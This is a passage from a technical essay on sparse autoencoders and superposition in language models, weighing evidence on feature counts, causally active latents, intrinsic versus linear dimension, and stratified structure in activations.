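Experimenters choose the number of latents before they train an SAE, so that number does not measure how many features a layer has. Gemma Scope has SAEs with 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents for the same layer of the same model, and at most one of these numbers can match the number of features in that layer.

Larger dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, instead of only adding latents for properties the smaller ones missed. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it means the smaller dictionary's count isn't necessarily a lower limit on the number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. A smaller dictionary had a direction for San Francisco in general, and a larger one had a cluster of similar directions for the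 Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz, the Presidio and other places in the city.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with a small example. Suppose a model has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and represents a text about a dog as the sum of the "pet" and "dog" directions.

- With one latent for the whole family, the SAE learns roughly the "pet" direction, and the latent fires for dogs and cats alike.
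- With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". Each text now needs only one latent, but no latent fires for pets in general.
- With three latents, it can learn all three directions, though a text about a dog then needs two active latents.

An SAE that pays for every active latent may prefer the merged pair even when it has room for a third.

They observed this in dictionaries trained on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector. The table shows how often the latent for "begins with the letter a" fired on inputs with four different beginnings.

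| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" mostly fired in place of the general one. In the largest dictionary, the general latent fired again alongside the separate ones. Part of the difference comes from the limit on how many latents could be active at once, which was 32 in the two smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit for the smaller ones, the dip in the middle disappeared. Too strict a limit can therefore cause splitting, and so can a single curved feature.

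Even at a fixed size, SAEs trained from different random starting points learn partly different latents. Researchers therefore usually argue that latents correspond to features by scoring them, for example by how well a description in words predicts when a latent fires. But poor SAEs can score well too. In a control experiment cited by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) constrained SAEs so that their directions hardly moved from random initial values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

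Training barely changed the directions in the control dictionaries, so those directions can't be a list of what the model represents. If these dictionaries still score nearly as well as fully trained ones, a million high-scoring latents are not evidence of a million features. A claim about the number of features needs a test that random directions fail. The control doesn't settle whether trained latents match features more often than random ones do, because these scores don't measure that.

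Similarity between directions is a stricter test, but it can also mislead. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions, then trained an SAE with 128 latents on its activations. In a good SAE, all 22 features had a latent pointing along nearly the same line, but two of those latents never fired when their feature was present. In a badly trained SAE, the number was 17. The two failures in the good SAE came from pairs of features that point in opposite directions along one line. The usual similarity score ignores the sign, so a latent for one feature also counts as a match for its opposite, even though it can't fire for it. Bal repeated the test on GPT-2 small with 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those seven had no causal effect. That sample is much too small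 to estimate a rate for real models, but it is a reason to check when latents fire and what effects they have, as well as their directions.

### Latents that fire and latents that affect the output

Sarkar and Deka made such a check on a large scale. They took seven Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each twice the size of the one before, and ran 200 passages from the Pile through the model. They chose dictionaries with about the same L0, the average number of active latents, so that differences in it would not distort the comparison.

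With a dictionary 64 times larger, the number of latents that fired on more than one token in 10,000 rose 15.6 times, from 15,973 to 249,566. The choice of cutoff affects this result considerably. If about 100 latents are active on each token, the average latent in a million-latent dictionary fires on about one token in 10,000, which is the cutoff. Many of the latents below the cutoff may be rare rather than dead.

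To measure influence, Sarkar and Deka gave each latent the score

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\,f_i(x)\right|,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the latent's strength and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move. The score estimates how much the predictions would change if one switched the latent off, assuming that the effect is proportional to the strength. For 1,000 latents they also measured the effect by direct intervention, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84.

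A latent counted as causally active if its score exceeded a threshold, which was set so that exactly the top 2% of latents in the smallest dictionary would pass. The starting count of 328 is therefore just 2% of 16,384, the size of that dictionary. Recalibrating the threshold in the same way for Gemma 2 9B gave 328 again, so the match between the two models is no evidence that larger models use the same number of causally active latents. Only the change in the count at a fixed threshold is informative. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the counts were 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427.

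A dictionary with 64 times more latents had only 4.35 times more causally active ones (95% interval 3.86 to 4.91). Most of the added latents had little influence of their own on these passages. They may describe details the model doesn't use, or they may result from splitting, in which several narrow latents share the influence of one broad latent and each falls below the threshold. Sarkar and Deka suggest that splitting caused the dip at 65,536 latents, but they couldn't test this because they hadn't kept the dictionary directions.

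The factor of 4.35 depends on matching L0 across dictionaries and on the choice of threshold. In the standard series of dictionaries, where L0 varies with size, the count rose 88-fold, from 328 to 28,801, which is faster than the dictionary grew. In the main robustness test, the growth factor was between 3.1 and 4.4 at the original threshold and stricter ones, but 12.3 at three tenths of the original and 21.4 at one tenth. Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance that the factor should stay below ten for at least four of five thresholds. It did so for three, and they report the test as failed. An appendix gives factors of 4.0 to 4.7 for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3 at three tenths. At the loosest threshold, the number of causally active latents grew faster than the number of firing ones, so the gap between the two applies only to latents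 with strong effects.

Sarkar and Deka also tried to estimate where the count would level off. They wanted to connect it to what they call causal dimensionality, which concerns the directions in which a small change to the activation changes the output. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to the activation, and let $\bar\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the average of $J^\top J$, scaled to add up to one. The causal dimensionality is

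$$\kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\lambda_i\ln\bar\lambda_i\Big).$$

It equals $r$ when $r$ directions matter equally and the rest don't matter at all, and it can't exceed $d$.

The paper estimates $\kappa$ by fitting a levelling-off curve to the four largest dictionaries, because calculating it directly would have taken too much compute. The estimate is 1,990, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130. Since $\kappa$ cannot exceed 2,304, the interval rules out only values below 545. The paper emphasizes the ratio of the estimate to the model's width, which is 0.86 with one type of curve and 0.77 with another. This ratio is as uncertain as the estimate, because the width is a constant. Another measure, which reflects how concentrated the influence scores are, gives about 280. It is also unclear whether the curve would level off at $\kappa$, because it describes the number of latents, and several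 latents can share a direction.

Two further controls weaken the case for treating causally active latents as features. Replacing the trained encoder of the smallest dictionary with a random one raised the number of causally active latents from 328 to 3,040, because nearly all the latents then fired. Since the number rose ninefold without a trained encoder, it can't be a count of features. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, Sarkar and Deka trained 24 SAEs, and the latents they selected matched none of those directions.

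The count also depends on which text is used. In a small Pythia model, 55 of the 56 latents that earlier researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement were in the top 5% by influence when the prompts tested agreement. On general text, the method found only 4% of them. The influence score can therefore identify latents that matter for a task, but a sample of 200 general passages will miss many that matter elsewhere. The count of 1,427 could be too high because of splitting or too low because of the narrow sample, and nobody knows which error is larger.

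### When a sparse dictionary is the only efficient one

These results suggest that a dictionary depends largely on its settings. Peng and colleagues make the strongest argument against this. They assume that a model has a definite set of features, which they call atomic, and prove that under certain conditions no other dictionary of the same or smaller size describes the activations as compactly.

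The first assumption is that every activation is exactly a sum of feature directions scaled by nonnegative strengths, with at most $K$ of the $M$ features active. The second is that no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling, so two different sets of strengths never produce the same activation. The third, richness, is that for every possible set of $K$ features, some inputs activate those features together with freely varying strengths.

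Now suppose that another dictionary, whose directions are also different enough, describes every activation exactly. The theorem says that it must be the atomic dictionary with its entries in a different order if any of the following holds:

- it has the same number of entries and the same limit on active ones;
- it has a lower limit on active entries, whatever its size;
- it has fewer entries and needs fewer than $2K$ active at once.

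Leaving out even one feature therefore means that some input will need at least twice as many active entries. Peng and colleagues compare this to a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might save a word by coining one for the pair, but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own.

The theorem rules out accurate dictionaries that are too small, unless they use many more active latents. It doesn't rule out larger dictionaries with the same limit on active entries, because one can always add unused directions to the atomic dictionary or give a common combination its own entry. Such excess latents make a large dictionary's size suspect as a count of features.

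Richness is also a very strong condition. With 131,072 features and 128 active at once, it requires every one of more than $10^{400}$ sets to be possible. The earlier example already violates it, because a text can't activate "dog" without "pet". A separate theorem covers such hierarchies under different assumptions, but its conclusion is weaker. An SAE can recover when the "dog" feature is active, but the feature's direction is not unique, because subtracting some of the "pet" direction gives an equally good description. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption that atomic features exist.

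Real SAEs also only approximate the activations, and they probably have fewer than $M$ entries. A further theorem shows that such dictionaries still recover the most common features, provided each of these is frequent compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary combined. This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to the square root of the dictionary size, which for 131,072 latents is 362 times an unknown constant. SAEs recovered many more features in simulations.

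The theory makes predictions that we can test without knowing the true features. If small dictionaries recover the most common features, their latents should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% and 69% of the directions, respectively, had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components from the same collections shared at most 15%, and typically about 1%, so the similarity of the texts can't explain all of the overlap between dictionaries.

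This is better evidence than the size of any dictionary, because arbitrary directions would not keep reappearing. Gemini Embedding 2 has about 2,970 stable directions and the Nemotron model about 2,840, hundreds of times more than the intrinsic dimensions that researchers report for language models. That is enough for the argument's second premise if "many thousands" becomes "a few thousand". But both counts are smaller than the number of coordinates in the model's embedding (3,072 for Gemini and 4,096 for Nemotron), so they don't by themselves show superposition. A direction could also reappear because it summarizes common texts well, even if the model doesn't use it as a unit. And both models produce one vector for a whole text, whereas a residual stream has one for every token. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

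## Why many features do not require a high intrinsic dimension

A set of intrinsic dimension $m$ can carry more than $m$ features, contrary to the argument's last premise. Suppose three arrows in a plane stand for red, green and blue, and only one colour can be present at a time, at any strength. The possible activations then form three rays from the origin. From any point on a ray except the origin, the only small movements are inwards and outwards, so the intrinsic dimension is one. Yet the set carries three features, because anyone who knows the arrows can tell from the activation which colour is present and how strong it is.

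*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same colours to illustrate the case where up to two can be present at once. With the arrows 120 degrees apart, the mixtures fill the plane, and each point comes from exactly one mixture. The intrinsic dimension is now two, still one fewer than the number of features. The premise therefore fails even for a plane, which has no corners or gaps.

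The gap is small here because a plane has little room. In higher dimensions it can be enormous.

### A thousand features, three at a time

Choose 1,000 directions $w_1, \dots, w_{1000}$ at random in a space of 100 dimensions. Let every activation be a sum of exactly three of them, with any positive strengths:

$$x = a\,w_i + b\,w_j + c\,w_k, \qquad a, b, c > 0.$$

Suppose features 12, 407 and 733 are active with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5. Each strength can change a little without affecting the other two, which gives three independent directions of movement. No fourth feature can switch on, because only three may be active. Replacing feature 733 with feature 50 would require first reducing feature 733's strength from 0.5 to zero, which is not a small movement.

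Different triples of features never produce the same activation, because two triples involve at most six directions, and six random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent. There are also only finitely many triples, so all points of the set close enough to a given activation come from the same triple as that activation. The intrinsic dimension is therefore exactly three.

The number of triples is

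$$\binom{1000}{3} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998}{6} = 166{,}167{,}000,$$

and each one contributes a flat three-dimensional piece. Together the pieces point in every direction, so the activations vary along all 100 axes, and PCA needs 98 or 99 components to capture 99% of the variance. All 1,000 features are present in the strong sense that the activation determines which three are active and how strong each one is.

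Ivanitskiy and colleagues summarise superposition with four quantities, each much larger than the one before: the number of active features (3 in this example), the number of neurons, which here are coordinates (100), the total number of features (1,000), and the number of possible patterns of active features (about 166 million). The intrinsic dimension equals the number of active features and doesn't limit the total number, so premise 3 is wrong.

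*Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces* (2009) describes the set of length-$N$ vectors with at most $K$ non-zero entries as a union of $\binom{N}{K}$ subspaces. It applies the same idea to signals that are sparse in an overcomplete dictionary, which has more elements than the space has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders are based on much the same assumption about activations.

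### Changing the rules of the example

Keeping the 1,000 directions and changing only which strengths can vary gives very different intrinsic dimensions.

| Rule for the features | Intrinsic dimension | Does the activation identify the strengths? |
|---|---|---|
| One active, any strength | 1 | Yes |
| Three active, any strengths | 3 | Yes |
| Three active, all sharing one variable strength | 1 | Yes |
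| Three active, every strength fixed at one | 0 | Yes |
| All 1,000 active, any strengths | 100 | No |

The linear dimension is about the same in all five cases.

When every strength is one, the set consists of 166,167,000 separate points. No small movement stays within the set, so its dimension is zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, in this on-or-off case, a linear readout followed by a threshold can still recover the active features if few enough are active for the width of the space. Premise 3 would instead imply that the set carries no features. A feature that is either present or absent, such as a text being in French, may therefore add nothing to the intrinsic dimension, however important it is to the model.

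When all 1,000 features are active, the activation can move in any of the 100 directions, so the intrinsic dimension reaches its maximum of 100. But 100 coordinates can't determine 1,000 feature strengths that vary independently. Many combinations of strengths produce the same activation, so in this example the features can't be recovered from the set with the highest intrinsic dimension. Elhage and colleagues describe the same ambiguity when features are less sparse than a superposed representation requires.

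The number of triples that occur also makes no difference, as long as every feature belongs to at least one. Just 334 of the 166 million could include all 1,000 features, and the dimension would still be three. This matters because real features don't combine freely. For example, "dog" never occurs without "pet".

A feature also doesn't have to be a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, model an activation as the sum of a few active features plus noise, where each feature has its own small subspace. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, allow features to be curved, with one direction per feature as a special case. In both models, the intrinsic dimension at a given activation, without noise, is normally the sum of the dimensions of its active features,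 and inactive features add nothing. Noise in every direction would raise the dimension to $d$ at very short distances, much as a real wire's thickness makes it three-dimensional up close.

### The reading that makes the premise true

Premise 3 does hold if "feature" means a continuous coordinate that can change slightly while all the other features stay fixed. If $N$ features can do this at the same point, one can move from that point in $N$ independent directions while staying in the set. A smooth set of intrinsic dimension $m$ has only $m$ such directions at any point, so $N$ can't exceed $m$.

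Lee and colleagues mean something close to this when they describe intrinsic dimension as a number of latent features. Their example is a phrase made of a determiner, a noun and a verb, which has three degrees of freedom however many words can fill each position. This is a reasonable use of "feature", but the word means something different in premise 2. A dictionary lists properties that occur anywhere in a large collection of text, and any one token has almost none of them.

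The argument for a contradiction works only if "feature" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If features are coordinates that all vary at one point, premise 3 is true, but premise 2 would have to mean that thousands of feature strengths can vary independently at a single activation. No dictionary result supports that, since even the million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has only about 107 latents active on an average token. If features are instead the properties that a dictionary lists, premise 2 may well be true, but premise 3 is false, so the contradiction doesn't follow under either meaning.

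### Intrinsic and embedding dimension in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain recordings, where thousands of neurons may respond to only a few variables. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish three quantities that different studies have called "dimensionality": ambient, embedding and intrinsic dimension. The ambient dimension of a recording is the number of neurons. Embedding dimension is the same as linear dimension, often with a threshold of 80% of the variance instead of 99%.

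Their example is a ring, which has an intrinsic dimension of one however it bends. A flat ring has an embedding dimension of two, while a warped one can have three or more. In a study they review, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the activity of cells tracking the direction of a mouse's head formed a ring, with each position on the ring matching a head direction. The ring was twisted, so its embedding dimension was much larger than one. Low and colleagues found that activity in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex of mice moving around a space had an intrinsic dimension of about three. Two of those dimensions corresponded to the animal's location, and the embedding dimension was again much larger.

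Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects what information the neurons encode, and embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes it. Spreading a few variables over many dimensions can help other brain areas read out different quantities without interference, though too many dimensions can make it harder to generalise. They are cautious about this explanation because there is little direct evidence that brain areas communicate through such linear readouts.

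Lee and colleagues cite this work to interpret their finding of low intrinsic and high linear dimension in language models. The comparison explains why the two dimensions can differ so much, but it could also make premise 3 look more plausible than it is. A mouse's head always has a direction, so the same variable applies to every recording, whereas a language model processes recipes, court judgments and computer code, and the properties that vary in one may be absent from another. Intrinsic dimension could still count the variables present in any one text, but it would not count all the variables the model can represent.

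The mouse's ring and the 1,000-feature example also differ in shape. The ring has a high linear dimension because it bends. In the 1,000-feature example, every piece is flat, and the linear dimension is high because the pieces point in different directions. Both sets have low intrinsic dimension and high linear dimension, so we can't tell them apart from these two measurements alone.

### Where the pieces meet

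A smooth manifold looks like flat space of the same dimension around every point. The set built from the 1,000 features does so inside each piece but not where pieces meet. If the rule allows fewer than three active features, the set includes points where the strength of feature 733 has fallen to zero and only features 12 and 407 are active. From such a point, turning on any of the other 998 features leads into a different three-dimensional piece. These pieces meet like the pages of a book at its spine, whereas a boundary in flat three-dimensional space would have only two sides.

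At a point with only one active feature, 498,501 of the three-dimensional pieces meet, and at zero all 166,167,000 do. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a stratified space. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (Li and Sarwate, 2025) defines it as a set built from manifolds of different dimensions, where the boundary of each manifold lies within those of lower dimension. Here the three-dimensional pieces have two-dimensional faces, the faces meet along rays, and the rays meet at zero.

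A union of flat pieces is not itself flat. *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008) gives the simplest case, a set of lines through zero. This set contains every multiple of each line's direction but no mixture of two directions. Similarly, the average of two activations with three active features each usually has six active features, so it lies outside the set of activations with three.

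The joins also affect measurements of dimension. Around an activation with two strong features and a third of small strength $\delta$, the set looks like flat three-dimensional space out to a distance $\delta$. Just beyond that distance are points from the other 997 pages. If all the pages are equally dense and the feature directions are orthogonal, a ball of radius $1.1\delta$ contains about 50 times as many points as one of radius $\delta$, compared with 1.33 times as many in flat three-dimensional space. An estimate based on this growth would give a dimension of about 40, although no piece has more than three dimensions. A sudden rise in apparent dimension with distance is therefore one sign that pieces may meet nearby.

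### Whether real representations form one manifold

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, developed a statistical test for such changes. For each token, they count how many others lie within a given distance and plot the count against the distance on logarithmic scales. The slope is the local dimension. On a smooth manifold without sharp bends, it should stay the same over short distances. They also test a looser structure, a fibre bundle, which allows the slope to fall with distance, as it does for a real wire, but not to rise.

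The test needs a limit on bending because a smooth curve that bends sharply enough can pass through any finite set of points. Robinson and colleagues therefore can't rule out every manifold. A rejection means the set either is not smooth near that token or curves too sharply for the test.

They applied the test to the vectors that four models assign to their tokens before the first layer.

| Model | Tokens | Rejections of a manifold | Rejections of a fibre bundle, shorter distances | Rejections of a fibre bundle, longer distances |
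|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The test rejects a manifold at only about one token in a thousand. The significance threshold is also one in a thousand, so without a correction for the number of tokens, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral. Robinson and colleagues report that their smallest p-values account for multiple testing. For the manifold test, these are below one in a million in all four models, so chance is unlikely to explain every rejection. The test's failure to reject a manifold at the remaining tokens is not evidence for one.

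The rises in slope are the most relevant result for a union of pieces, but only 23 occur among roughly 165,000 tokens. Several are at tokens with more than one role, such as "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb. A word with two uses might well lie where two pieces meet, but this interpretation came after the results, and the test can't show what kind of irregularity it detects.

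Robinson and colleagues also cite the variation in estimated dimension as evidence against a connected manifold, which would have the same dimension everywhere. In Mistral, the middle half of the short-distance estimates runs from 9 to 220. In Llemma, however, all three quartiles equal 4,096, the full width of the model, which suggests that the short-distance estimates are not always reliable. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) had already proposed that tokens lie on a stratified manifold. According to Robinson and colleagues, that paper found some tokens so isolated that the dimension around them was zero.

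All this evidence concerns a fixed list of vectors, one per token, but the dimension estimates behind premise 1 come from activations after the model has taken context into account. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities can persist through processing. For almost any choice of transformer weights, a long enough response preserves the structure of the space of prompts. Using their short-distance estimate for Mistral, 97 output tokens would be enough. But the theorem applies to all those output tokens together, so it doesn't establish that the activations at any one layer have the same irregularities.

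Mabrok instead proposes that, from the first layer onwards, all of a layer's possible activations lie on one smooth, connected manifold. His evidence is that TwoNN estimates peak between 19 and 22 in six small models, and that his measurements of local curvature are very low. But a union of flat pieces can also have a low intrinsic dimension, and it has no curvature inside any piece. He also used only about 1,800 activations per layer. In 20 dimensions, nearest neighbours in a sample of that size are roughly 70% of the cloud's radius apart, so his measurements can't resolve small neighbourhoods.

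Li and Sarwate looked for several strata in last-layer activations. They combined 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news articles, and trained a small network to sort the activations into groups. The number of principal components needed to explain 75% of a group's variance ranged from 2 to 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 5 to 15 in RoBERTa. This is weak evidence for separate strata, because they set the number of groups to five in advance. The network would also divide one continuous cloud into five groups, and those groups could easily need different numbers of components.

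The argument that data can lie on several pieces is better developed for images. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) models image datasets as separate connected manifolds that can each have a different dimension. According to Schulte, the main observation behind this view is that images of one class seem to share a manifold, while different classes are disconnected. The estimated dimension also varied between classes. This evidence comes from images rather than a network's activations, and the image manifolds are separate, whereas the pieces in the sparse-feature example touch.

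*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) is closer to the sparse-feature case. It finds that the observations a transformer receives while playing a simple game don't form a manifold in its embedding space. The local dimension generally spikes shortly before the agent reaches a goal state, and the paper conjectures that strata intersect there. One would expect such a spike near a join, but uneven sampling and curvature can also make local measurements vary, even on a manifold. *Local Topology Measures of Contextual Language Model Latent Spaces* (2024) points out that a body of text samples a model's space unevenly. For instance, more words can plausibly replace a noun than a preposition, so the points around nouns may be more spread out.

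*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that a smooth manifold approximates the data within each sufficiently small neighbourhood of meaning. This makes local estimates of dimension meaningful without specifying how the neighbourhoods fit together. The sparse-feature example satisfies the assumption everywhere except where its pieces meet.

The counterexample to premise 3 holds however this question turns out, because it only has to be possible. It shows that a low intrinsic dimension is logically compatible with a very large number of features. It doesn't show that real models are built this way, and Bhalla and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that about their own, more general model. The example's numbers also don't obviously match those of real models. Its intrinsic dimension is three because three features are active, but a typical large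 dictionary has around 100 latents active on each token, while most estimates of intrinsic dimension are between ten and a few tens. And a random sample of 10,000 activations from the example would contain, on average, fewer than one pair from the same piece, so an estimator based on nearest neighbours would have almost no chance of measuring each piece's three dimensions.

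## Whether the number of active features agrees with the measured dimension

The 1,000-feature example implies that if an activation is a sum of $k$ feature directions whose strengths vary freely, its intrinsic dimension should be $k$. The closest thing to a measurement of $k$ in a real model is an SAE's L0, which is commonly between 50 and 250, well above most estimates of intrinsic dimension. So the number of features active at once is still hard to reconcile with the measured dimension, even though the total number of features no longer is.

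Two papers offer some precedent for expecting the two numbers to match. *Dimension Estimation Using Autoencoders* (2019) uses a penalty that pushes small entries of an autoencoder's code to zero, then counts the large entries that remain to estimate the data's intrinsic dimension. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider data spread over several manifolds. They argue that a point on a two-dimensional manifold needs only two active entries, and that points on another manifold can use a different two. But their decoder can be any neural network, so it can follow a curved manifold. The decoder of a language-model SAE only adds up fixed directions, so it may need more active entries to do the same.

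### Both numbers for the same layers

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) seem to be the only researchers to publish both the number of active features (L0) and the intrinsic dimension for the same layers of the same model. In *The Geometric Wall*, they ran TwoNN on 50,000 activations per layer from C4, a collection of web text, and measured L0 on activations from other documents in C4. The intrinsic dimension was between about 15 and 26 at three layers of Gemma 2 2B (5, 12 and 19) and three of Gemma 2 9B (9, 20 and 31). The public SAEs for these layers come in many versions, with L0 ranging from about 10 to 300.

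Reconstruction error fell at every layer as L0 rose, so the additional latents describe something in the activations that the dimension estimate of 15 to 26 doesn't reflect. Choosing a version with an L0 of 20 would make the numbers agree, but it would omit those latents. The million-latent dictionary for layer 12 of the 2B model has 107 active latents, so each would account for only a seventh to a quarter of a dimension on average.

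This comparison also tests whether the gap arises because the two numbers usually describe different tokens. Lee and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension on the last tokens of 17-word texts, whereas L0 is an average over tokens at every position. If that difference explained the gap, an estimate from ordinary running text should be close to L0. The estimates of Zaher and colleagues are somewhat above ten, so the choice of tokens may matter a little, but they are far below 107. Wang and colleagues also sampled tokens from every position, in different models, and their estimates peaked at 15.

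The figure of 15 to 26 is approximate. Zaher and colleagues averaged estimates for individual points, and an ordinary mean of such estimates tends to be too high, so correcting for that would widen the gap.

### Neighbours with different active latents

TwoNN can only measure the dimension of one flat piece if a point's nearest neighbours lie on the same piece, which means having the same support. For an SAE with 64 active latents out of 16,384, the number of possible supports is

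$$\binom{16384}{64} \approx 4 \times 10^{180}.$$

This calculation describes what the dictionary allows, not what occurs in practice. If every set of 64 active latents were equally likely, two tokens would share 0.25 active latents on average ($64^2/16384$). Even the best match for a token among 10,000 others would share only about four of its 64 latents, so nearest neighbours would almost never lie on the same piece.

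But this doesn't explain why the estimates are low. Suppose the 16,384 directions are random, the space has 2,304 dimensions, and each active strength is between 0.5 and 1.5. A rough calculation for 10,000 such activations gives a TwoNN estimate of about 150, more than twice the true dimension, because nearly all the points are about equally far apart, as they would be in a round cloud with many dimensions. Sparse sampling alone therefore makes the estimated intrinsic dimension differ from L0, but it makes the estimate too high.

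In practice, some sets of active latents are far more likely than others. Under the uniform assumption, each latent would be active on 0.4% of tokens, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents that are active on more than 10%, over 25 times as often. The set of active latents also depends on the subject of the text, since a token in a recipe activates latents that a token in a court judgment does not. Zaher and colleagues drew 50,000 activations from about 5,000 documents, or about ten per document, so some nearest neighbours may come from the same document and share many latents.

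If a few common latents also have large strengths, they could make up most of the distance between activations. The TwoNN estimate would then mostly reflect those few, as it does for the elongated cloud with ten long axes and 1,000 short ones. This version of the explanation can account for an estimate near ten, but only because the latents differ greatly in how much they contribute, and the huge number of possible supports plays almost no part.

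One way to check is to vary the sample size. As the sample grows, neighbours should share more latents, and the estimate should keep changing until most neighbours lie on the same piece. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports one comparison in which the TwoNN estimate fell from 13.5 with 625 points to 10.2 with 5,000. That drop of about a quarter is too small to explain a gap between 20 and 107, but an eightfold increase in sample size is also tiny compared with the number of possible sets of active latents. Counting how many latents each token shares with its nearest neighbour would be more informative.

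### Strengths that don't vary freely

An active latent adds a full dimension only if its strength can change while the others stay fixed. When the three active features in the earlier example shared one variable strength, the dimension fell from three to one.

An SAE can create the same kind of dependence even when the data form a straight line. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that are all multiples of one vector $v$ of length one. Choose a perpendicular vector $u$, also of length one, and an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, and give the SAE the two directions $d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u$ and $d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$. For any positive $a$,

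$$a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-).$$

Both latents are always active with equal strength, and the reconstruction is perfect. Two more latents pointing the opposite way cover negative values of $a$. Since $\theta$ can be any angle in the range, infinitely many dictionaries describe this one-dimensional set with an L0 of two.

Curvature can create a much larger gap. Near a point on a curved surface of dimension $m$, small movements have $m$ coordinates. To first order, the position on the surface depends on those coordinates, and to second order it also depends on their squares and products, of which there are $m(m+1)/2$. Each of these can push the surface in a new direction, so even a small patch can extend in up to

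$$m + \frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

directions. That is 135 for $m = 15$ and 377 for $m = 26$. Zaher and colleagues use this count to explain why an SAE with 50 active latents can't follow the curvature at the six layers. It also means that a surface with their measured dimension could occupy 100 or more latents at once, whose strengths would all depend on the same 15 to 26 coordinates. The count is an upper limit, though, and a real surface could bend in far fewer directions.

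Features can also depend on each other because of what people write about. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), the features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each input is a list of ones and zeros recording which of these words occur in a chunk of text. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress this list into a shorter vector and rebuild it. With $f_i$ for the presence of word $i$ and $w_i$ for its direction, the rebuilt value is

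$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative results with zero and $b_i$ is a constant. The sum is interference from other words. In the usual account of superposition it is noise, and the network has to remove it. But "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps to rebuild the other. The months formed a circle in a network that compressed the 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions. Stronger compression, or a penalty on large weights during training, also made words with related meanings cluster.

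If the words are so strongly correlated that their covariance matrix has rank $r$, every list of feature values lies in an $r$-dimensional space, and so do the activations. With $r = 10$, a hundred words could be present at once while the activations have an intrinsic dimension of at most ten.

However, this can't be the whole explanation for language models, because a set confined to a ten-dimensional flat space would also have a linear dimension of at most ten. Lee and colleagues measured linear dimensions of around 1,000. Prieto and colleagues describe the covariance of real text as only approximately low-rank, with most of the variance in a few directions. This fits the low participation ratios Lee and colleagues found.

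The words in this experiment are either present or absent, so the experiment provides no evidence about how freely the continuous strengths of a language-model SAE's latents vary. Still, some dependence between these strengths seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap, since it can lower the local dimension without lowering L0 or the linear dimension.

### L0 as a setting of the autoencoder

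The comparison also assumes that an SAE's L0 is close to the number of features active in the model. But experimenters choose L0, and they usually assume no particular value is correct.

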